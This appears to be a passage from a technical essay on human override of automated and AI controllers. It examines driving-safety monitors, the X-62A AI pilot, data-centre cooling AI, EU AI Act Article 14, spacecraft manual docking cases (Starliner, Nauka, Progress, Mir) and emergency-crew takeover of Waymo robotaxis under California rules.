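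A real car would also have to allow for the monitor's delay. Each check took about 0.365 seconds, nearly all of it spent building a picture of the scene from the cameras. If the checks ran one after another, four would take almost 1.5 seconds. At 15 m/s, a three-second prediction reaches 45 metres ahead, and the car would travel 22 metres before the takeover, leaving 23 metres, barely enough to stop when braking at 5 m/s². The backup's driving rules also use a braking figure of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on dry asphalt, so a real car would need gentler settings and an earlier trigger.

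The same group also found that when several cars have monitors, two that meet at a junction without signals may each switch to a cautious backup and wait for each other indefinitely. In *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a roadside computer decides which car goes first and sends a safe path to each car it judges unsafe. This cut violations by 87.80% in simulation across seven driving systems. But it depends on a radio link and lets an outside computer direct the car, so the person's disconnect has to block those commands too.

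### A fighter jet and a cooling system

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots. AI agents flew it through fighter manoeuvres in 12 test flights in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Test pilots fly aboard and can disengage the AI (The Aviationist, 2026).

In April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A toward another aircraft. DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel programme that tested improved safety rules, which stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. The X-62A thus has both automatic limits and a person who can disconnect the AI. The intercepts are evidence of what the AI can do, but assessing the override would require a record of each disconnection,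 including how long it took and the aircraft's state when the pilot took over.

The pilots aboard are also trained for this work and expect the AI to fail. A passenger in a driverless car, or an operator on a quiet night shift, may need much longer to react.

In 2018 Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling at several Google data centres. Every five minutes it received readings from thousands of sensors and chose settings to save energy. The local control system checked those settings against the operators' limits before applying them. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and control then passed to the ordinary rule-based automation.

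Leaving AI mode there removes the newest and least predictable layer but keeps the familiar local control system, so operators don't have to run the pumps by hand. This is usually the better first step in a plant. If the fault is in the local control system itself, leaving AI mode won't help, and operators need another way to run the equipment.

### Shared sensors and needless takeovers

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the AI can miss the same obstacle. If a dirty camera hides a pedestrian, the AI plans a path through that spot and the monitor approves it. Running a second copy of the same software doesn't help, because both copies have the same faults. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a system for supervising AI agents in engineering work, describes using different designs as the established defence against shared faults in nuclear plants.

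The monitor should therefore have at least one sensor of a different kind. ASTM allows several monitors with different methods and inputs, and requires checks that measurements agree with each other and with known physics. A simple radar that can only trigger braking would detect some of what a camera misses. A person looking through the windscreen is also independent of the cameras, unlike a remote operator watching the camera picture.

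When Wang and colleagues gave Argus perfect information about the scene, it eliminated missed stop signals, but the reduction in collisions on the shorter routes rose only from 51% to 57%. Most of the remaining collisions must have come from the prediction, the timing or the backup's driving.

The other main objection is that the monitor will intervene when nothing is wrong. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and operators who see many false alarms may stop trusting the monitor or turn it off. The share of interventions that are needless also rises as the AI improves. If a good AI driver needs intervention once every 10,000 kilometres and the monitor intervenes needlessly once every 100 kilometres, 100 of every 101 interventions would be needless.

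Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss real hazards, as the ten-route trial suggests. Making needless takeovers less disruptive is usually better. Argus helps because its backup keeps driving and then returns control, whereas an emergency brake would leave the car stopped in the road. The backup can slow gently while there is room and brake hard only when the car nears the minimum distance it needs to stop. The designer should also set a maximum rate of false alarms per hour or per kilometre before testing starts, since ASTM asks for an acceptable rate in the specification.

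### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to decide not to use it, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article does not require a separate monitor or switch, but a stop that works independently of the AI is much easier to defend as compliant.

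The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. An AI system used only to improve efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that adjusts a power station's cooling could therefore count or not, depending on the consequences of a bad adjustment.

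AI requirements for machinery will come through the machinery regulation, and Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the authorities must take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules.

Article 14 refers to halting the AI system in a safe state, which need not mean halting the machine. This distinction matters for machines that cannot simply stop. On this reading, a button that disconnects the AI would comply if it left a verified backup running the cooling pumps, but not if it stopped the pumps too.

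## Making sure manual control does not depend on what has failed

A person who disconnects a faulty controller can use only the equipment that still works. The designer therefore has to list everything manual control needs and check whether each item would survive the faults that would make someone take over. Spaceflight offers good examples because a crew in orbit can't stop and wait for a mechanic, and flight controllers and investigators have described several takeovers in detail.

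### Listing what manual control needs

Operating a machine by hand takes five things:

- Actuators that respond, with enough force in every direction the person may need.
- Sensing, by eye or by instrument, that is quick and accurate enough to steer by.
- Power for the actuators, the instruments and the controls.
- A communication link, if the person is not at the machine or needs help from someone elsewhere.
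- Authority to command, meaning that the machine accepts orders from this person, in this place, at this moment.

For each fault, the designer records whether it removes, weakens or does not affect each item on the list. A hand controller may work well after a computer crash but do nothing after a valve failure.

An item shared by the automation and the manual control can make them much more likely to fail together. Suppose the automation fails on one trip in 1,000, and manual control is out of order on one trip in 100. If the two fail independently, both fail on one trip in 100,000. If a shared item instead causes one in ten of the automation's failures to disable manual control as well, both fail on about one trip in 9,200, roughly eleven times as often. Making the manual control's own parts ten times as reliable improves this only to about one trip in 9,900, because nearly all the remaining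 risk comes from the shared item.

### Starliner and the missing thrusters

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Starliner normally flies itself, but NASA requires crews to be able to override the automation, and the two practised this on the first day. According to Boeing's *Starliner Manual Piloting Demonstrations Successful* (2024), the astronauts worked out which way the craft was pointing without help from its three flight computers. They also changed speed by hand, to show that they could break away from the station's orbit, and pointed the craft for re-entry.

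These tests covered the loss of the computers, but every manoeuvre in them relied on working thrusters. The next day, as Starliner approached the station, its fault-detection software took five thrusters out of use. NASA's February 2026 investigation report, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), says Starliner could no longer move forward and could not dock until some of the thrusters were working again. It also had weaker control of pitch (nose up or down) and yaw (nose left or right).

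A hand controller only sends a request. A pilot whose aircraft has lost its engine can still glide, because the moving air acts on the wings and control surfaces. In orbit there is far too little air for that, and a capsule moves or turns by expelling gas from its thrusters. If no available thruster can push it forward, moving the stick forward does nothing, even if nothing is wrong with the stick, the wiring or the pilot.

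Designers should count spare thrusters separately for each direction, because the total number still working can be misleading. A spacecraft has six degrees of freedom, three of movement and three of rotation. Because a thruster can push but not pull, controlling all six takes at least seven thrusters in a suitable arrangement. A craft with 20 thrusters, of which only four push forward, can't move forward after losing those four, although 16 still work. When Starliner returned without a crew in September 2024, a thruster on the crew capsule failed, leaving only one for that axis. According to the NASA report, losing that one too would have killed any crew aboard.

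Starliner's crew flew by hand for about an hour on docking day, according to Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024). Wilmore praised the craft's precision and was tempted to give it the best possible score on test pilots' handling scale. Such a score describes how well a craft responds with the thrusters it has at the time, but not how it would respond if more of them stopped working.

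The ground team recovered four of the five thrusters by commanding a test firing of each, according to New Space Economy's summary of the report, and Starliner then docked automatically. The investigators endorsed the decision to continue. Backing away for a second attempt, or returning to Earth at once, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew at greater risk.

According to the summary of the investigators' report, which SpaceQ (2026) reproduces, manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the software taking the thrusters out of use. The summary lists three probable causes or contributing factors: oxidizer partly vaporizing, Teflon valve parts deforming and restricting the flow, and the demand from the guidance system's firing requests. The underlying cause was still unknown when NASA released the report, according to Aerospace America. The third factor suggests,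 though, that heavy use of the thrusters mattered. Manual control uses the same thrusters, so switching to it could not have repaired them.

There are good reasons for software to shut off a suspect thruster. Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021) recounts how a thruster on NASA's Gemini 8 stuck on in 1966 and spun the capsule at up to 300 degrees per second. Neil Armstrong and David Scott regained control with a separate set of thrusters intended for re-entry, which forced them to end the mission early. Their override worked because it used separate thrusters and they could switch to them without waiting for anyone.

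Starliner's recovery depended on people on the ground. A designer who lets software disable actuators should therefore record who can re-enable them, and whether that person can do so without a radio link. That person also needs some evidence that the actuator still works, such as a brief test firing.

### Nauka and the wait for a ground station

Three years before Starliner's crew lacked the thrusters to carry out their commands, the space station's crew could not command a module whose thrusters worked perfectly. Nauka, a Russian laboratory module weighing about 20 tonnes, docked with the station on 29 July 2021. About three hours later, as the crew prepared to open its hatch, the module began firing its thrusters as if to pull away. The Russian space agency said a brief software failure had caused the module to carry out a command to withdraw.

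Astronauts on the International Space Station could see the Nauka module's thrusters firing, but the module could receive direct commands only from ground stations in Russia, according to EarthSky's *The Nauka module mishap that sent ISS tumbling*. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021) includes posts by Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director on duty in Houston. He explained that nobody had yet set up a way to command Nauka through the station because it had only just docked. The next pass over Russia was about 70 minutes away, so there was "no way to stop" the module.

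Controllers could only counter Nauka's thrusters by firing others. They first used those on Zvezda, the station's Russian service module, but Nauka's had more leverage because Nauka stuck out from the station. A thruster's turning effect is its force multiplied by its distance from the axis of rotation, so a thruster 5 metres from the axis has to push twice as hard to cancel one 10 metres away. The controllers then added the thrusters of a Progress cargo ship docked at another port.

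The table gives the sequence in US Eastern time. NASA issued the statement *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021) the same day.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9:29 a.m. | Nauka docks | NASA |
| 12:34 p.m. | Station starts to drift; a warning appears in Houston | Astronomy; EarthSky |
| 12:42 p.m. | Mission Control declares loss of attitude control | Astronomy |
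| 12:45 p.m. | Flight controllers notice the firing, in the same-day version | NASA |
| About 12:50 p.m. | Nauka's thrusters stop, after some 15 minutes | Calculated from EarthSky |
| 1:29 p.m. | Controllers regain attitude control | Astronomy |
| About 1:45 p.m. | Station next passes over Russia | Calculated from SpacePolicyOnline |

The accounts differ on several points. NASA first reported that the station had turned 45 degrees, a figure from the first minutes, when Nauka was still firing. Five days later it corrected this to about 540 degrees. Scoville said the station then had to turn another 180 degrees to return to its normal orientation. The 12:45 time in NASA's statement is probably rounded or a late entry, since Mission Control had already declared a loss of control by then. According to the Russian statement, Zvezda quickly countered the disturbance, but Scoville said it was failing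 to do so until the Progress joined in.

It is also unclear why Nauka stopped. Astronomy reported the next day that the module had run out of propellant, but Scoville said some days later that the reason was unknown. Either way, nobody switched it off, and the space station was already back under control by the time the Russian ground stations could have done so.

The station turned slowly, at no more than 0.56 degrees per second, and the crew did not feel it. If the thrusters had kept firing until the station passed over Russia, with the same net effect, the rate could have reached about 2.6 degrees per second (0.56 × 70/15). This is a crude estimate, since the propellant might have run out first and the Progress was helping to resist the turn. Scoville was relieved afterwards that the solar arrays and radiators were still attached, which suggests that a faster spin might have torn them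 off.

Opposing runaway actuators with a second set is a poor substitute for switching them off. The second set must be stronger than the first and uses up its own propellant, and the opposing forces strain the structure between the two sets.

### TORU and the docking of Progress MS-33

Russia's Progress cargo ships normally dock by themselves using Kurs, a radar system. The backup system, TORU, lets a cosmonaut on the station fly the ship by remote control. According to *Collision in Space*, a NASA analysis of the 1997 accident on Russia's earlier station, Mir, one hand controller turns the ship and another moves it in a straight line. A radio link carries these commands to the ship's thrusters. A television camera on the ship sends back a picture, so the cosmonaut steers as if looking out from its nose.

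On 22 March 2026, one of Progress MS-33's two Kurs antennas failed to unfold after launch. NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Launches to Resupply Station Crew* (2026) reported that all other systems were working as designed. The fault weakened the automatic system's sensing but did not affect the thrusters, power or radio link, so TORU could replace the missing sensing with a camera and a person.

According to *Progress MS-33 docks at ISS* (Zak, 2026), the ship still made the long approach automatically. At about 16:05 Moscow time on 24 March, when the ship was roughly a kilometre away, cosmonaut Sergei Kud-Sverchkov tested TORU and found that it worked. The crew switched to TORU at about 16:25, while the ship held its position near the station (the planned distance was 200 metres). About four minutes later, Russian mission control cleared the approach. The ship stopped briefly 3 metres out and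 touched the docking port at 16:40:47.

TORU doesn't need the Kurs antennas or radar, but it uses the ship's thrusters, power supply and docking mechanism. A thruster failure like Starliner's would have disabled both systems. TORU also depends on things the automatic system doesn't need, including a video link, a command link, a clear view and a cosmonaut who has practised recently.

The extra things that manual control needs can fail unnoticed while the automatic system is working. On the first flight of the Progress MS type, a cosmonaut tried TORU when the ship was 15 kilometres away and got no response because of a communications fault, according to Spaceflight101's *Inaugural Progress MS arrives at ISS after smooth Docking*. The ship docked automatically, without TORU as a backup. Until it was 400 metres away, it could still have drifted safely past the station and tried again. A test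 is most useful when the ship is still far enough away to call off the approach if manual control fails.

Kud-Sverchkov had two days' warning, but in February 2021 Sergey Ryzhikov had to take over another Progress when its automatic system had trouble moments before docking (Clark, 2021, *Progress freighter docks with space station to help discard Russian module*). A crew member can take over that late only if they are already at the console, with the picture on the screen and the link tested.

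### What the operator on Mir could not measure

On 25 June 1997 Vasily Tsibliev, the commander of Mir, used TORU to bring in Progress M-34. The ship hit the station's Spektr module and punctured it. The thrusters, radio link and video all worked, and the ship responded to Tsibliev's commands, but he had no way to measure its distance or closing speed.

Kurs equipment came from Ukraine and had become expensive, so Russian controllers wanted to know whether TORU could replace it over longer distances. Until then, operators had taken over within 200 metres of the station. In March 1997 Tsibliev tried it from 8 kilometres, but the video picture never appeared, and the crew guessed that the ship passed between 30 and 200 metres from the station. Engineers suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the video. For the June test they turned the radar off, which also removed the measurements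 of distance and speed. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* concludes that engineers must analyse the new failures that a new system introduces.

Tsibliev had to judge distance by comparing the size of Mir's image with a grid on a small television screen. The image's size is inversely proportional to distance, so it grows each second by a fraction *v*/*d*, where *v* is the closing speed and *d* the distance. At 5 kilometres, it grows by 0.1% a second at the planned 5 m/s and by 0.13% at the ship's actual speed of about 6.5 m/s, a difference too small for anyone to see on the screen.

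Measuring the image twice doesn't help much. Suppose the ship is 1,000 metres away, closing at 5 m/s, and the operator measures the image twice, 30 seconds apart. The true distances are 1,000 and 850 metres. If each measurement can be 5% too high or too low, the calculated speed can be anything from about 2 to 8 m/s.

The real conditions were worse. According to NASA's *Collision and Recovery*, the ship approached from above, so the camera showed Mir against moving clouds that looked much like the station. Turning the ship to keep Mir in view shifted the picture as sideways drift would, and also added to the closing speed. The two other crew members, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, waited at the windows with hand-held laser rangefinders but could not see the ship when they needed to. Mir was out of radio contact with Moscow, so nobody there could warn the crew.

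According to *Collision in Space*, continuous braking began about 250 metres from the station, a minute before the ship struck it at about 3 m/s. If the ship slowed steadily, it was moving at about 5.3 m/s when braking began and decelerated at about 0.039 m/s². The formula *v*²/2*a* gives a stopping distance of about 365 metres, so the commander needed to start braking about 115 metres, or 20 seconds, earlier. These figures are approximate, and the commander was also trying to steer below the station.

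By comparison, Kud-Sverchkov's ship covered its last 200 metres in about 12 minutes, an average of 0.3 m/s. With the same deceleration, it could have stopped in a little over a metre, or in less than 3 metres at a speed 50% higher. Both men flew by hand for about 16 minutes, but Kud-Sverchkov started 200 metres away and the other man started 6 kilometres away. Manual control with poor measurements can be safe if the machine moves slowly enough that a misjudgement does no harm.

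Russian and joint investigators disagreed about the cause. In a statement reproduced in Cowing's *Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)* (1997), RSC Energia, the company responsible for Mir, held that the main cause was the commander's failure to follow written procedures, because he braked late and did not cancel the sideways drift. Ryumin, who gave the statement for the company, conceded that the test had not used all the instruments available for monitoring the approach. The US-Russian Stafford-Utkin Joint Commission's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* (1999) found no single root cause. It listed the missing measurements, poor planning, an inadequate safety review, a tired crew and more than five months without simulator practice.

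The joint account is more convincing. The commander did brake late, but the procedure required judging speed from a screen that did not show enough to do so. In Russian simulations after the accident, some cosmonauts also hit the station or missed the docking port, and the only one who braked successfully had partly ignored the instructions. Some caution is needed with those results because many of the simulations probably made the ship harder to control than it was.

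Simulations also showed that in many cases the ship would have missed Mir if nobody had touched the controls. Planners had aimed it about a kilometre behind the station to give a margin of safety. Aiming to miss is a good principle for any remote approach, because the vehicle then passes harmlessly if the operator loses the link or the picture. But the margin disappears once the operator steers onto a course that meets the station, as docking eventually requires.

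The commission accepted manual docking with TORU at close range, where tests had shown it to be controllable. For longer approaches in normal operations, it required that the crew have readings of distance and closing speed, preferably from a laser rangefinder with a display. It also wanted experimental approaches to take place only in contact with mission control, and the flight engineer to help the commander. Spaceflight101's *Progress MS set for Manual Undocking* describes a similar division of work in a 2016 test on the International Space Station, in which one cosmonaut flew the ship in from 200 metres while another measured its distance from a calibrated camera view.

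### Power for the last resort

To seal off the leaking module after the collision, the crew had to disconnect or cut cables that ran through its hatch, including some that carried electricity from its solar arrays. The station began to tumble, its batteries ran down and its main computer shut off. Three weeks later, a tired crew member unplugged the wrong cable and caused another blackout, during which the crew discovered that they could not switch on their Soyuz escape craft unless the station had power.

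The Soyuz escape craft was a separate vehicle with its own engines, but its start-up depended on the station. A crew would be most likely to need it after a disaster that had also cut the station's power. A drawing may show two power systems without showing that one is needed to start the other, so the reliable way to find such a dependency is to turn off the main supply under controlled conditions and then try to start the backup.

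The crew had one way to measure the station's spin without electricity. After the first blackout, Foale held up a thumb against the stars at a window and timed their movement to estimate how fast the station was turning. The crew radioed the estimate to Moscow, and controllers there fired Mir's engines to stop the spin. The recovery still needed a little power for the radio, which the crew had only when a solar panel happened to catch the sun.

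### The four cases compared

Power did not decide whether manual control worked in any of these cases, so the table leaves it out.

| | Actuators | Sensing | Link | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starliner, 2024 | Five thrusters out of use; no forward motion | Enough to fly by | Ground team needed it to recover thrusters | Crew could steer; ground team restored thrusters | Docked after four thrusters returned |
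| Nauka, 2021 | Runaway thrusters, stronger than the first set that opposed them | Crew could see the firing | Next Russian ground pass about 70 minutes away | Russian ground stations only | Station turned about 540 degrees |
| Progress MS-33, 2026 | Worked | Camera, from about 200 metres | Station to ship; tested before use | Cosmonaut on the station | Docked by hand |
| Progress M-34, 1997 | Worked, with weaker braking than normal | Camera, from 6 kilometres; no measured distance or speed | Station to ship worked; no contact with Moscow | Cosmonaut on Mir | Hit the station |

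One missing item was enough to make manual control fail. More simulator time would not have given Starliner forward thrust, and a second set of hand controllers would not have helped on Mir. Limited money for improvements should go to the item that would be weakest in the most likely fault.

### Local shut-off for any module joined to a station

Authority can rest with people on the spot or with people far away. A ground team has more specialists, more data and more time, which is why it could bring Starliner's thrusters back. People aboard can act while the link is down. A shut-off, like the exit from a protection, has to take effect before the machine does serious harm. With Nauka, Mission Control declared a loss of attitude control eight minutes after the drift began, but the command would have had to wait about 70 minutes, and a more skilled ground team could not have shortened that wait.

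From the moment a module with its own thrusters latches onto a station, the people aboard must be able to shut those thrusters off without help from the ground or the module's computer.

Timing is the difficult part, because the shut-off has to work before the latches close. Nauka spent about three hours attached to the station without a local command path, because setting one up was planned for after docking. One option is a radio link like TORU's, which the crew tests while the module is still far enough away to turn back. Another is a hardwired switch in the docking mechanism that cuts power to the thruster valves once the latches have closed. This suits valves that spring shut without power.

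The switch should not cut power to the thrusters on first contact alone, because a module that bounces off the docking port needs them to back away. The crew also needs a deliberate way to restore power, either to undock the module or to use it later to help steer the station.

The main objection to a switch that shuts off a module's thrusters is that someone might press it by mistake. This would do little harm on a newly docked module, because the station is already controlling its own attitude. Once the station relies on those thrusters, a mistaken shutdown would do more harm, and a second set has to be ready before anyone uses the switch. A cover over the switch makes an accidental press less likely.

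Restoring the thrusters can be slower. As with reconnecting an AI controller, it should require a second approval. In this case the ground team should give it, because they can check whether the false command is still waiting in the module's computer. If the crew loses contact with the ground and the station needs those thrusters to survive, the crew must be able to restore them alone, and the procedure should state when they may do so.

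The rule also applies on the ground. When a power plant connects a battery unit or generator that the supplier operates remotely, plant staff need a breaker on their side that the supplier's software can't hold closed. In both settings, the connection is not complete until the people there have used the shut-off and seen the equipment respond.

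## Letting emergency crews take over a driverless car

A driverless taxi may stop in front of a fire engine, whose crew then have to move it within a minute or two. Power plant staff can practise with a shut-off before they need it, but the fire crew may never have sat in a driverless taxi or been trained to use one. The override has to let emergency crews move the car without letting thieves take it.

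### The steps at the roadside

California requires driverless car companies to publish instructions for emergency crews. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers the electric Jaguar I-PACE, which the company runs as a driverless taxi.

| Step | What Waymo tells crews to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the car | Look for the roof sensors, white body and company name; check for passengers | In smoke or darkness, it looks like an ordinary stopped car |
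| Stop it driving off | Open a door and leave it open; chock the wheels | The doors are locked, so the crew must break a window or ask staff to unlock them |
| Reach the company | Call the hotline, scan a code on a front side window, or press a button on the steering wheel | There is a queue or no signal, or the crew gives the wrong location |
| Get manual mode | Identify themselves and ask staff to authorise it | Checking identity takes time |
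| Confirm manual mode | Try to change gear, or to switch the car on or off | A dead battery gives the same result as a refusal |
| Move the car | Drive it, or load it onto a flatbed truck | The truck cannot get through |

Opening a door is the most useful of these steps because crews can do it without anyone's permission. The car will not drive itself while a door is open, an airbag has deployed, the gear selector is in Park or the parking brake is on. Crews need this because a stopped driverless car may start again. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Crews also need the chocks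 because an open door does not keep the wheels from rolling.

Emergency crews can drive the Waymo car only with the company's consent. In autonomous mode, the gear selector, parking brake and start-stop button do not respond to a person in the driver's seat, and the buttons on the steering wheel only start a call to staff.

After a crash, the test for manual mode can fail even when the automation is off, because the gear selector needs the car's ordinary 12-volt battery, which the crash may have disabled. If the gears don't change, the crew should still assume the car is in autonomous mode and keep the door open.

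Opening the boot also depends on the company. Waymo tells crews to open the bonnet, boot and all doors before they cut the 12-volt supply, but the boot's electric latch does not work in autonomous mode, so a crew that can't reach the company can't follow the sequence as written. For emergencies like this, Waymo accepts that crews may use any appropriate means to get the car off the road, although this will probably damage its sensors.

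### Austin, 1 March 2026

The procedure worked quickly in Austin, Texas, after a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in the city's nightlife district. A Waymo car was blocking the street as an ambulance approached, and the ambulance driver had to find another route. A police officer then got into the car and drove it into a nearby parking garage, according to KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance*.

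The officer took control within a minute and a half of arriving, and the road was clear within two minutes. Officials said the crews had followed the established protocol, so that time probably includes getting Waymo's authorisation. It does not include the time the car had already been in the way, which mattered more for the ambulance's progress. Local emergency officials said the obstruction did not significantly affect the response.

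In its statement to the press, Waymo thanked first responders and said it remained committed to continuous learning, but did not explain why the car had stopped there.

Preparation helped. The ambulance service said its crews train for driverless cars that stop or do not respond. Elsewhere in Texas, Dallas was still working out its protocols, although Waymo had begun operating there the week before the shooting. Waymo says on its page for first responders that it has trained more than 35,000 responders at over 150 agencies. But a large emergency draws in crews from neighbouring towns, some of whom will be seeing the car for the first time.

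### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A trained officer with a working phone line can easily move one driverless car. On 20 December 2025, however, a power cut put out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets.

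These figures, from a California State Assembly paper, count stops, not cars. One car can stop many times, so the number of cars was probably much lower. The paper doesn't give the number of cars that people drove away manually. It reports only that the cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot, and that they have since received an update to help them deal with dead signals.

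An update of that kind deals with only one cause of a fleet-wide stoppage. An earthquake, a flood or a mobile network failure could also stop a whole fleet, and crews would again be calling the company all at once.

### How many staff it takes to answer in 30 seconds

California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. What that takes depends mostly on how closely together the calls arrive.

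Suppose requests for 300 cars arrive at the same moment, and each takes three minutes of a staff member's time. Answering them all within 30 seconds takes 300 people, because nobody finishes one request in time to take another. With 20 people, the work takes 15 rounds of three minutes, and the last cars wait 42 minutes.

| How the 300 requests arrive | Staff needed to answer within 30 seconds |
|---|---|
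| All at once | 300 |
| Evenly over 5 minutes | 150 |
| At random over an hour | 24, for more than 99% of requests |

In the second row, each person handles two requests. The third row uses Erlang C, the standard formula for call centres. On average, 15 people are busy (300 × 3/60), but 15 is not enough because requests arrive in clusters. With 16 people on duty, about 62% of requests would wait longer than 30 seconds. With 24, about 2.2% of requests would arrive when everyone is busy, and about 0.5% would wait longer than 30 seconds.

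No company will keep 300 staff on standby for a power cut, but the 30-second rule covers only calls from emergency officials, which are far fewer than the cars' requests for help. If all 31 of the San Francisco dispatchers' calls had arrived at random times within one hour and taken ten minutes each, 12 staff reserved for them would have answered more than 99% within 30 seconds. The company could therefore have avoided the 53-minute wait without a huge workforce by reserving staff for emergency calls. On ordinary days those staff could do other work, as long as they could drop it at once.

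Staff must answer calls promptly, check who is calling, find the right car and have the authority to release it. They also need a single command that can move or release every car in a street, because handling cars one at a time creates a queue.

Remote staff also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin because a remote assistant had wrongly told the car it could, according to a preliminary federal finding that KSAT reported. Companies' policies and qualifications for this work vary widely, as Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated the companies, told the federal regulator in March.

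### What California's rules require

The duties come from California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), which took effect on 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote them into its permit rules. For cars in public service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies them to vehicles under 10,001 pounds that can drive without anyone ready to take over. The company must certify that:

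- Staff answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds whenever the car is on a public road.
- A crew standing near the car can reach staff within 30 seconds through a voice link.
- Staff can immobilise the car, allow an emergency official to move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- The company orders its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message.
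- If the car has an override system, police and firefighters can use it to immobilise or move the car, and the company trains them to do so.

The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, so a car may take longer to leave. The DMV's draft went further, but the agency changed the wording after commenters objected that it exceeded the statute, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. A car that has stopped because of a fault may be unable to carry out the order, and a crew will still have to move it. Fire and police departments should register in advance, since a company has 30 business days to give a new agency the information needed to start sending these messages.

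The regulation also requires access to a manual override only "if equipped", so a company doesn't have to fit one. The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists this access among the new requirements but leaves out the words "if equipped".

The statute defines the override as a system in the vehicle that "allows someone physically present to move the vehicle". It refers back to older requirements that the vehicle have an easily accessible way to engage and disengage the automation, and that the operator be able to take control in several ways, including by the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. This wording does not require the override to work without the company's approval, so a system like Waymo's, in which staff must first authorise manual mode, appears to comply.

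Only law enforcement and firefighters have a right to use the override. The rules count ambulance crews as first responders, so they can call the company, and staff may allow them to move the car. If an ambulance meets the car first, as in Austin, the paramedics would need that permission. There is little reason for the difference, since paramedics drive emergency vehicles for a living and may be the only crew there.

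The list of staff powers is also loosely drafted, because it puts "or" between immobilising the car, letting an official move it and moving it on request. On a literal reading, a company whose staff could only immobilise cars might claim to comply, although an immobilised car still blocks the road. The sensible reading is that staff need all three powers and use whichever the official asks for.

Companies must now also report on cars that become stuck. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each report to include how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether a first responder, a remote driver or a tow truck moved it. These reports should provide the count that is missing for San Francisco. However, they cover only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive, so a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then sets off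 by itself might never appear in them.

Some of these rules may not survive a legal challenge. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, points out that requirements for in-car equipment, such as the voice link, may conflict with the federal government's authority over vehicle design. California's statute gives way to federal regulations where the two conflict.

### The federal regulator's letter of July 2026

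The US federal government has so far relied on pressure. On 8 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers of driverless cars about what it called a clear pattern of interference with emergency crews. In its announcement, the agency described cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters.

In its letter, NHTSA said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and called the inability to detect them and respond properly a "functional insufficiency". It told companies to put their resources into fixing the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings with them. According to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, the agency wanted solutions by the end of July but specified no penalties.

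Better detection would prevent more harm than any override, because nobody has to move a car that stays clear of the scene. But no detector is perfect, so a company's answer to the regulator should also cover what happens after the software fails. The most useful figure would be the time from when a car first blocks a crew to when the lane is clear, with the slowest cases listed separately because an average would obscure a wait like San Francisco's.

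### Quick access and theft

A thief could use an override that is easy to operate. Waymo seems to have tightened control over the years. In the 2019 version of its guide, for a Chrysler minivan, crews entered manual mode by pressing a combination of buttons on the steering wheel, as 9to5Google (2019) reported. Anyone who learned the combination from the published instructions could have driven the minivan away. By 2024, crews had to ask Waymo to authorise manual mode, according to a training bulletin from the Culver City Police Department (2024) in California.

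A designer can reduce the conflict by treating stopping and driving separately. Anyone should be able to stop the car, since a bystander may be the first to see someone trapped underneath. However, people can abuse a stop. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and a hostile stranger could strand a passenger in the same way. But opening a door already stops Waymo's car, so an outside stop button would add little to that risk. The company should watch for abuse, help the passenger and keep the stop available.

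Crews need to prove who they are before driving the car away. Approval by phone is the most flexible method, but it fails when the network is down or the company's phone queue is long. A physical key works without a network, though people lose and copy keys. A one-time code from the crew's own dispatcher avoids the company's queue if the car can check the code by itself.

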